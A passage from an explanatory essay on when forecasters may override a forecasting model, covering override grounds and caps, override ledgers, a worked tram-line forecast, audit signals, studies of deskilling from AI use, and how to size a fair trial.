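The best argument for banning overrides is that people can't reliably tell when the model is wrong. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies comparing the predictions of mental health practitioners with those of statistical methods. In the most stringent set, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. If a person is less accurate than the model and poor at recognising its mistakes, most of their overrides will make the forecast worse.

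A ban on overrides doesn't have to waste what people know, because their first forecasts already carry weight in the final forecast and they can give the model new facts. An override lets one person's view count for more than the rule allows, and others can put pressure on that person. A sales director, for example, can press an analyst to raise a number, which wouldn't work on a formula. Fildes and colleagues cite a study of product managers at a multinational company in which 92% of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

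However, a model that is better on average can be badly wrong on a particular question, and the break-even condition concerns only that question. The 13% advantage comes from comparing people with formulas across all cases, so it doesn't show how well people do when they follow the formula but override it in one case in fifty.

Discretion is most valuable when conditions change, because a model fitted to past data may keep relying on relationships that no longer hold. Fildes and colleagues say people can be extremely useful at such times, since they may know about a disruption that the model's settings don't reflect. The 2006 working paper also cites substantial evidence that experts' adjustments for special events improve economic models' forecasts.

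The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, objected more broadly that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right that the group figure leaves out features of the individual. But someone who says 50% instead needs to know which feature matters and roughly how much, because otherwise they are replacing a figure based on some evidence with a guess.

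Someone also has to answer for the forecast. A client who lost money because the team published 90% after hearing about the broken leg won't accept the excuse that the formula allowed no exceptions. It would be unfair to hold an analyst responsible for a number they couldn't change, but the person who chose the rule can answer for it, and can reasonably defend a rule that does well over hundreds of questions and occasionally fails. Holding people accountable for their forecasts can also amplify some biases, according to a review cited in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021).

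The evidence supports a narrow right to override the model better than it supports a complete ban or an unrestricted right. A ban makes sense for a team that produces thousands of similar forecasts with a well-tested model, because facts that would justify an override are rare and nobody has time to look for them. A team that forecasts a few dozen unusual events a year has much more reason to allow overrides, but it has to rely on strict conditions because it sees too few outcomes to learn quickly whether its people use them well.

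### A workable rule

The team starts by listing the acceptable grounds for an override. For each one, it should first try to correct the model's forecast.

| Ground | What the person has to show | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A dated fact the model did not have | The source, its date, and its absence from the model's material | Run the model again with the fact |
| A misread question | The exact wording next to the model's explanation | Run it again with the wording clarified |
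| A failed data source | The wrong or missing value and the correct one | Repair the source and run it again |

This list excludes a general feeling that the number is too high. It also excludes a different reading of evidence that both the person and the model had, because the person's first forecast already reflects that reading. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook, similarly advises adjusting only for important information that the model doesn't contain.

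The list would also exclude some good overrides. In a financial crisis, a model with all the current news may still rely on patterns from calmer times. A team that expects such cases can add a fourth ground for overriding, which applies only if the person names the assumption that has failed and a second person agrees. The team should score these overrides separately, because people can easily claim that past patterns no longer apply.

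The person then writes down the reason before the outcome is known. For example, an analyst might write, "The company named a new finance chief on 14 March. The model's latest article is from 11 March. I would move from 40% to 70%, because the vacancy was the main obstacle to filing." Anyone can later check the dates, and can check the claim about the vacancy against past listings.

In an experiment on adjusting statistical forecasts, Goodwin (2000) found that people used the forecasts better and were more accurate when they either had to record a reason for an adjustment or had to explicitly request a change to the default statistical forecast. Asking people for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast was less successful. A team can easily adopt both successful methods with a form that shows the default and unlocks only when someone requests a change and gives a reason.

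The form should require the person to choose a ground from a short list and add a sentence or two of explanation. This takes little time and makes the entries comparable. An optional notes box is not enough. In a survey cited by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Three of the four had software with a notes feature, but their planners couldn't use the notes to explain past adjustments.

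The rules should limit the total distance a person can move a forecast from the default, including through repeated overrides. A limit in log-odds is safer than one in percentage points, because a 15-point limit would let someone raise a forecast from 3% to 18%, six times the original chance. With a log-odds limit of 0.6, a person could move a forecast from 40% to 55%, from 90% to 83% or from 3% to about 5%. The team can also refuse very small overrides. Moving a forecast by 3 percentage points improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0009 even if the new number is exactly right, which isn't worth the paperwork unless the forecast is near 0% or 100%.

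An alternative to capping overrides would be to halve every one, but people could easily defeat this by asking for twice the change they want. Under a cap, they gain nothing by exaggerating, unless they exaggerate a small change to reach the cap.

A tight limit on changes may still give people enough control to accept the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' results on a standardised test, and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the limit made little difference. They also forecast better, because more of them used the algorithm, which was the better forecaster. The experiment is therefore evidence that allowing small changes makes people more willing to use a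 model, but it doesn't show that those changes improve the model's forecasts.

A second person must sign off on any move beyond the cap. They should see the default and the new fact, check the source, and write down their own probability before seeing the one requested, so that it doesn't anchor them. A cautious team can then issue whichever of the two probabilities is closer to the default. In the professor's case, if the first person wants 2% and the second says 5%, the team issues 5%. Unlike a tie-breaker, the second person judges only the effect of the new fact, not the whole question. If nobody is available in time, the cap applies. No study described here has tested this arrangement, but it allows for real broken legs without leaving the decision to whoever believes they have found one.

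Finally, the team enters every override in a ledger and scores it against the default:

gain = (default − outcome)² − (final forecast − outcome)²

A positive gain means that the override helped. The entries below are hypothetical.

| Question | Ground | Default | Requested | Issued | Happened? | Gain | Gain without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company files by 31 March | New fact | 40% | 70% | 55% | Yes | +0.158 | +0.270 |
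| Candidate wins the seat | New fact | 60% | 80% | 73% | No | −0.173 | −0.280 |
| Currency ends the month above its target | Failed source | 85% | 30% | 30%, with second signature | No | +0.633 | +0.633 |

The last column shows whether the cap itself is helping. The ledger should also include override requests that the team refused, because otherwise the team can't tell whether its grounds for overriding are too strict. The default forecast has to be the one the team would have issued after correcting any error it could fix. Otherwise people will get credit for overriding mistakes that a rerun would have removed.

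A single good or bad result is weak evidence of whether a person's overrides help. Suppose a person always moves the forecast from 40% to 55%. If the true chance is 70% each time, the average gain will typically be twice its standard error after about 17 overrides. If the true chance averages 55%, the moves help less, and reaching that point takes about 175 overrides. Most people will never make that many, so the team should pool the entries by ground and by size before it judges individuals.

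## Running the protocol on one question and auditing it

In this invented example, a city council must decide in June whether to pay for an autumn campaign advertising its new tram line, and it asks a forecasting team how likely the line is to open in time. The team first defines the question as whether the line will carry paying passengers by 30 September, according to the operator's website. Trial runs don't count. The analyst and the model may both use anything published before 9 a.m. on 12 June. The team has already chosen a review threshold of 0.8 in log-odds. Its default rule is a weighted average that gives the analyst a weight of 0.32, based on the team's resolved questions.

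The analyst reads for 35 minutes and enters 70%, mainly because the safety regulator certified the line on 10 June. She notes that a serious shortage of drivers would lower her forecast to 45%. The software locks her entry. The model forecasts 40% in a fresh session that contains nothing she wrote.

The gap is 1.25 in log-odds, so the team reviews the question. Both sides read the wording the same way, but the model's newest article is from 6 June, and its rationale gives the missing safety certificate as the main obstacle. The team reruns the model with the regulator's announcement, and the model's forecast rises to 55%.

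The analyst also learns from the model's rationale that the operator is still recruiting drivers. She finds that it needs only four more, so she moves to 68% rather than 45%. The remaining gap of 0.55 is below the threshold, so the team doesn't need a tie-breaker. The default rule gives 0.32 × 68 + 0.68 × 55 = 59%.

The analyst still thinks 59% is too low, but she has no grounds for an override. The rerun took the certificate into account, and her 68% already reflects her view of the remaining risks. The team issues 59%. Without the review, the formula would have given 50%.

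### Scoring the example

| Forecast | Score if the line opens in time | Score if it doesn't | Expected score if the true chance is 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's first forecast, 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.254 |
| Model's first answer, 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.278 |
| Model's rerun, 55% | 0.203 | 0.303 | 0.244 |
| Analyst's revision, 68% | 0.102 | 0.462 | 0.250 |
| Formula without the review, 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
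| Final forecast, 59% | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.242 |

If the line opens late, the model's original forecast scores best, even though it did not account for the certificate. A team that learned from this question alone would conclude that it should stop giving its model the news. If the line opens in time, the analyst's first forecast scores best, and the hour spent on the review seems wasted.

Even if 59% is exactly right, the 70% forecast will score better whenever the line opens, which is 59% of the time. The 59% forecast's expected advantage is 0.012, while chance shifts the difference between the two scores by about 0.11 in either direction. It would take about 320 unrelated questions like this one for the average advantage to be twice its standard error.

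### The record for each question

| Field | Entry in the example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question and source | Paying passengers by 30 September; operator's website | Whether both sides answered the same question |
| Information cut-off | 12 June, 9 a.m. | Whether one side had later news |
| What the person read | Local news, regulator's notice; no market prices or AI summaries | Whether the first forecast was independent |
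| First forecast | 70%, locked at 9:50 after 35 minutes | Unaided accuracy and effort |
| Reason, and what would change it | Certificate issued; 45% if drivers are seriously short | Whether later revisions follow the person's own plan |
| Model's forecast | 40%, with the model's version, prompt and number of runs | Whether anyone reran it until they liked the answer |
| Gap and threshold | 1.25 against 0.8 | Whether the team reviewed what it should have |
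| Cause of the gap | Model missed the announcement of 10 June | Which faults keep coming back |
| Model's rerun | 55%, with the added document | What the new fact did to the forecast |
| Person's revision | 68%; four drivers still to recruit | How far people move, and why |
| Default rule | Weight of 0.32 on the person, giving 59% | Whether the team applied the rule it had chosen |
| Override | None requested | Who departs from the rule, and on what grounds |
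| Final forecast | 59% | What the client received |
| Outcome and scores | Blank until October | Everything that depends on accuracy |

Software can fill in most of these fields, so the record should take a person about five minutes per question.

### Signs that the protocol is failing

People's first forecasts can drift towards the model's because they learn to guess its answer or find ways to see it early. An auditor can track the typical distance between the two forecasts. At a weight of 0.32, a typical distance of 20 points makes the team's score 0.0087 better than the weighted average of the two individual scores. At 10 points, the benefit falls to 0.0022.

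The distance also shrinks when both sides become more accurate or the questions get easier. To distinguish these causes from imitation, the auditor can compare people's first forecasts with those of a model the team has never used. If people have moved closer to the familiar model but not to the unfamiliar one, they are probably imitating the familiar model.

When several people forecast the same question, the auditor should also track the variance between their first forecasts. A drop like the one among SAGE users who could see a model's forecast would suggest that the model is influencing people before the reveal, perhaps through a shared research assistant. The auditor should compare variance only across similar questions, because people agree more about events that are nearly certain.

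A person who never revises their forecast is treating the reveal as a formality, while someone who always moves halfway to the model, whatever its reasons, would move just as far towards a bad forecast. Moving towards the model is normal, since a good second opinion usually pulls a forecast in its direction. The auditor should check whether people move further when the model's rationale contains a fact they lacked. The auditor can also slip a deliberately wrong model forecast into a set of practice questions and see who objects.

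If overrides do worse than the default on average, the override ledger will show a negative average gain. Many requests citing the same kind of missing fact suggest that the news search is faulty and that the team should repair it.

The locked first forecasts also show whether people's unaided accuracy is falling. Raw scores depend on how hard the questions were, so the auditor subtracts the score of a reference forecast on the same questions, such as the market price when the person locked their entry. If a person who used to trail the market by 0.01 now trails it by 0.03 over a large number of questions, they have become either less skilled or less careful. The time they spent and the reasons they gave may show which. People who normally use a model for research should also forecast a few questions each quarter without any AI.

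### Whether working with AI weakens unaided skill

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

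Budzyń and colleagues think that relying on the AI made the doctors less attentive without it, but their study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but may have missed other differences. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had any AI, as one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

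A few doctors also account for most of the fall. The detection rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 points among the 14 men. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. Rates tended to fall furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could mean those centres had been lucky before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against blaming the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

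A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, not a significant change. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and the less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

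The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. That is only mildly reassuring for a forecasting team, because someone who makes first forecasts and also sees a model's answers every week is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

There seems to be no study of how well forecasters do on their own after months of working with a model. The closest evidence is *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025), which compares financial analysts' reports from before and after the data provider FactSet added an AI assistant in December 2023. After the change, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered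 complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day.

A machine-learning model that used the same information did not get worse, so the analysts probably had more material than they could check. But Xue and colleagues measured work that analysts did with the AI available, so the results don't show whether the analysts' unaided skill changed. The researchers also observed only citations of FactSet, not who used the assistant.

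Ming reports that in seven volunteers from the Berkeley pilot, a brain signal that some researchers link to mental effort was about 43% weaker in people who copied the model than in people who had no model. Ming presents this only as a reason for further study, because the sample was tiny, the measurements were unblinded and researchers dispute what the signal means.

Experiments on other tasks have found that people's unaided performance can fall within minutes or weeks of using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with arithmetic or reading for 10 to 15 minutes did worse after it was removed, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people who had just used an AI to judge whether information was true became less accurate without it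 over four weeks. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later got 3.42 items a minute right on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

People can also improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between two rounds. By the second round, the form of AI help that had worked best in the earlier research no longer made a significant difference, and a version that showed the AI's judgements and confidence made raters less accurate. Combining human and AI judgements according to confidence still helped. A forecasting team should therefore re-estimate its weights and retest its rules regularly, even if nobody's skill has declined.

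### A fair test of the protocol

A large organisation could test the protocol on its own questions. Everyone would get the same questions, model, information cut-off and deadline, and the organisers would randomly assign people to one of three groups. The first would have free access to the model, the second (model-first) would see the model's forecast before entering their own, and the third (human-first) would follow the record-then-reveal procedure.

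The organisers can calculate the formula's result from the human-first group's locked forecasts without recruiting anyone else. For the tie-breaker, they need extra people to judge the questions with large gaps. Reusing the forecasts assumes that people forecast equally carefully whichever rule will settle the question. If that seems doubtful, the formula and the tie-breaker each need their own group. The trial should also score the model alone, which takes almost no extra work.

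Randomising people means each person works under only one arrangement, but in a small trial one group may happen to get the better forecasters. Another option is to randomise questions, so that each person works under every arrangement and differences in skill largely cancel out. However, habits from one arrangement can then carry over to the next. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, using AI on Monday may make a person's forecasts without it worse on Tuesday. They call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works with and without AI in random order. Long blocks with a break between them would reduce the carry-over, but a trial about lasting skill should randomise people.

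The choice of questions also affects a trial's result. Good Judgment argues that nobody has established whether the top AI systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices. It also says that some of the benchmark's "market questions" can be answered from sports databases or climate records. To account for this, a trial can include questions that have no market price, in the same proportion as in the team's normal work.

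The organisers should write down the main comparison, the scoring rule and the conditions for dropping a question before the trial starts. Ming plans to do something similar in a follow-up study by defining the styles of working with a model in advance and assigning people to them where possible.

### How many questions the test needs

For each question, the organisers subtract one arrangement's Brier score from the other's. Suppose they want to detect an average difference of 0.02, and these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction when there is none, they need

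questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.02)² = 441

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference to 0.01 would quadruple the number required, from 441 to about 1,760. Comparing five arrangements with the model alone, and tightening the false-alarm limit to 1% for each comparison, would instead raise it from 441 to about 660.

The standard deviation depends on how far apart the two arrangements' forecasts are. When events are about as likely as not, it roughly equals the typical distance between the forecasts, so 0.15 means they usually differ by about 15 percentage points. If they differed by 30, the trial would need four times as many questions. A short pilot can estimate the standard deviation before the organisers commit to the trial.

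The spring results of Metaculus's comparison of professionals and bots imply a standard deviation of about 18 points on Metaculus's own scale. At that level, detecting a true gap as small as the 1.25 points observed would take about 1,650 questions. Detecting the summer gap of 0.26 points, which Wilson reports, would take about 38,000 questions if the standard deviation stayed the same.

All these figures hold only if the questions are unrelated. For related questions, such as five about the same election, the usual correction is to multiply the number of questions by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their score differences. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so 441 questions become about 970.

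Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because ten people who forecast the same 44 questions produce 440 forecasts but only 44 outcomes. Teammates also share articles and arguments, so a trial that randomises teams has to count teams as well as people. And if a protocol suits some people better than others, 400 forecasts from two people show little about how it would work for anyone else.

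Even careful researchers can end up with too few cases. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The standard formula requires about 1,376 per phase, so 688 is enough only if the two groups are pooled. The main results were for separate groups, and each group alone had about a 50% chance of detecting that rise. The researchers also treated colonoscopies by the same doctor as independent when they calculated the sample size, though their later analysis accounted for the correlation.

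### What a small team can keep

Most of the protocol's time goes into the first forecast. A team that spends 35 minutes on each of 100 questions a month uses about 58 hours. If 16 questions need a half-hour review and every record takes five minutes, reviews and records add about 16 hours, or a little over a quarter. An insurer, a bank or a government department that already pays people to forecast can manage the extra hours, provided it has a second person for reviews and another to break ties. A team with thousands of routine questions can't run the full procedure on all of them, but it can issue the model's forecasts for most and use the procedure on a random sample and on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

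At 10 unrelated questions a month, a trial of 441 questions would take more than three and a half years, and the team would probably replace its model several times in that period. Small teams should therefore pool their records with other teams that use the same rules.

Someone working alone can still write down the exact question, a probability, the main reason for it and the fact that would change it most, then email this to themselves for a time stamp. They then put the question to the model in a fresh session, without their own number, and record its answer. If the two probabilities are far apart, they look for a misreading or a missing article and run the model again. They use a plain average of the two as the final forecast until they have enough outcomes to estimate a weight.

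A person working alone has nobody to break ties or approve a large override, so the cap on overrides always applies. They can calculate the scores and the weight from a spreadsheet that records the question, the two original forecasts, any revisions, the final forecast and the outcome. The same spreadsheet shows whether their original forecasts are drifting towards the model's.
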